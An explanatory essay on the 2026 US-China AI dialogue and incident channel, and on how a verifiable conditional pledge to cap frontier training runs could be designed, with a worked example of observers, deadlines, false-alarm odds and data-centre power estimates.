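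### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Before Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in late September, the Center for American Progress urged the two governments to discuss explicitly how to moderate the speed of AI development. They agreed to the more modest steps of holding a dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and setting up a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House called the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue. Neither government announced any limit on its developers.

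They also described the problem differently. Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said during the visit that it must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). They discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but did not specify them. According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Bessent, the treasury secretary, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this.

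Neither side has said how it would respond to the other's actions, so none of this is a conditional pledge. The incident channel may still be the most useful result so far, because two governments that made their restraint conditional on each other's would need a quick way to ask about a suspicious data centre before reacting to it.

### A pledge that two rivals could use

A usable conditional pledge needs a trigger that both sides can recognise, an observer both will believe, a deadline, and a rule for what happens if they disagree about the facts. Of these, the European offer had only a deadline, its target year. Australia's had a fairly clear trigger and, later, an observer, but no rule requiring the government to accept the observer's finding.

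Nuclear arms control is an easier case. Lewis (2026), in *The 700 Club*, suggests that the United States, Russia and China each pledge to keep no more than 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers. All three are already below that number, and satellites can count the weapons, so the pledges would need a list of which systems are covered but no inspectors. Lewis concedes that the old counting rules fit China awkwardly. An AI pledge would need an observer with more access than satellites provide.

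Suppose State A promises that for six months from 1 March its developers will carry out no training run above 10^27 operations, provided that State B does the same. The pledge might contain these terms:

| Element | Terms |
|---|---|
| Trigger | By 15 February, B issues the same binding order and lists every data centre with more than 50,000 advanced chips |
| Observer | Three engineers from countries that both accept, with satellite images and electricity records from suspected sites |
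| Deadline | The engineers report within 21 days of a complaint, and the pledge ends on 31 August unless both states renew it |
| Disagreement | A majority of the engineers decides. If they cannot tell, the complaining state may double its ceiling and the other may match it |

The last rule is necessary because alarms will often be false. Suppose each monthly check on an honest state has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly suggesting a breach. Two honest states would go through 12 checks in six months, and the chance of at least one false alarm would be

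1 − 0.9^12 ≈ 72%.

If the other side could start racing after any alarm, the agreement would probably collapse even if nobody had cheated. If the engineers investigated each alarm and wrongly confirmed one false alarm in ten, the chance of a collapse over a false alarm would fall to about 11 per cent.

On 20 April, say, A's analysts notice that a data centre missing from B's list has started drawing 60 megawatts. A's developers want to begin a larger run at once, but under the pledge they must wait for the engineers. At 1.5 kilowatts a chip, including cooling, the site could run about 40,000 chips, too few for B to be required to list it. If each chip performed 10^15 operations a second at 40 per cent of capacity, the site could have done about 7 × 10^25 operations in the 50 days since 1 March. That is 7 per cent of the ceiling, so the engineers can tell without going inside that the site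 could not have breached the ceiling on its own. The electricity records also show demand falling every night, as it would if the chips were serving customers. A withdraws its complaint, and the ceiling stays in place.

A site drawing 600 megawatts, with ten times as many chips, could cross the ceiling on 12 May, 72 days after the pledge began. The engineers' 21 days would run out on 11 May, so a deadline even a few days longer would be too late. If B refused to hand over its records because the site was military, the engineers would report that they could not rule out a breach. A could then raise its ceiling to 2 × 10^27 operations. B would lose some of A's restraint but not all of it, which gives B a reason to offer other evidence. The rule should apply only if the engineers confirm that the site is large enough to break the current ceiling. Otherwise, A could invent complaints to get a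 higher one.

These terms would probably work between two governments in the second game, which want to keep the deal and mainly need reassurance. A government in the first game would look for a way around them, and could split the same 400,000 chips among ten unlisted sites, each of which would look exactly like the false alarm.
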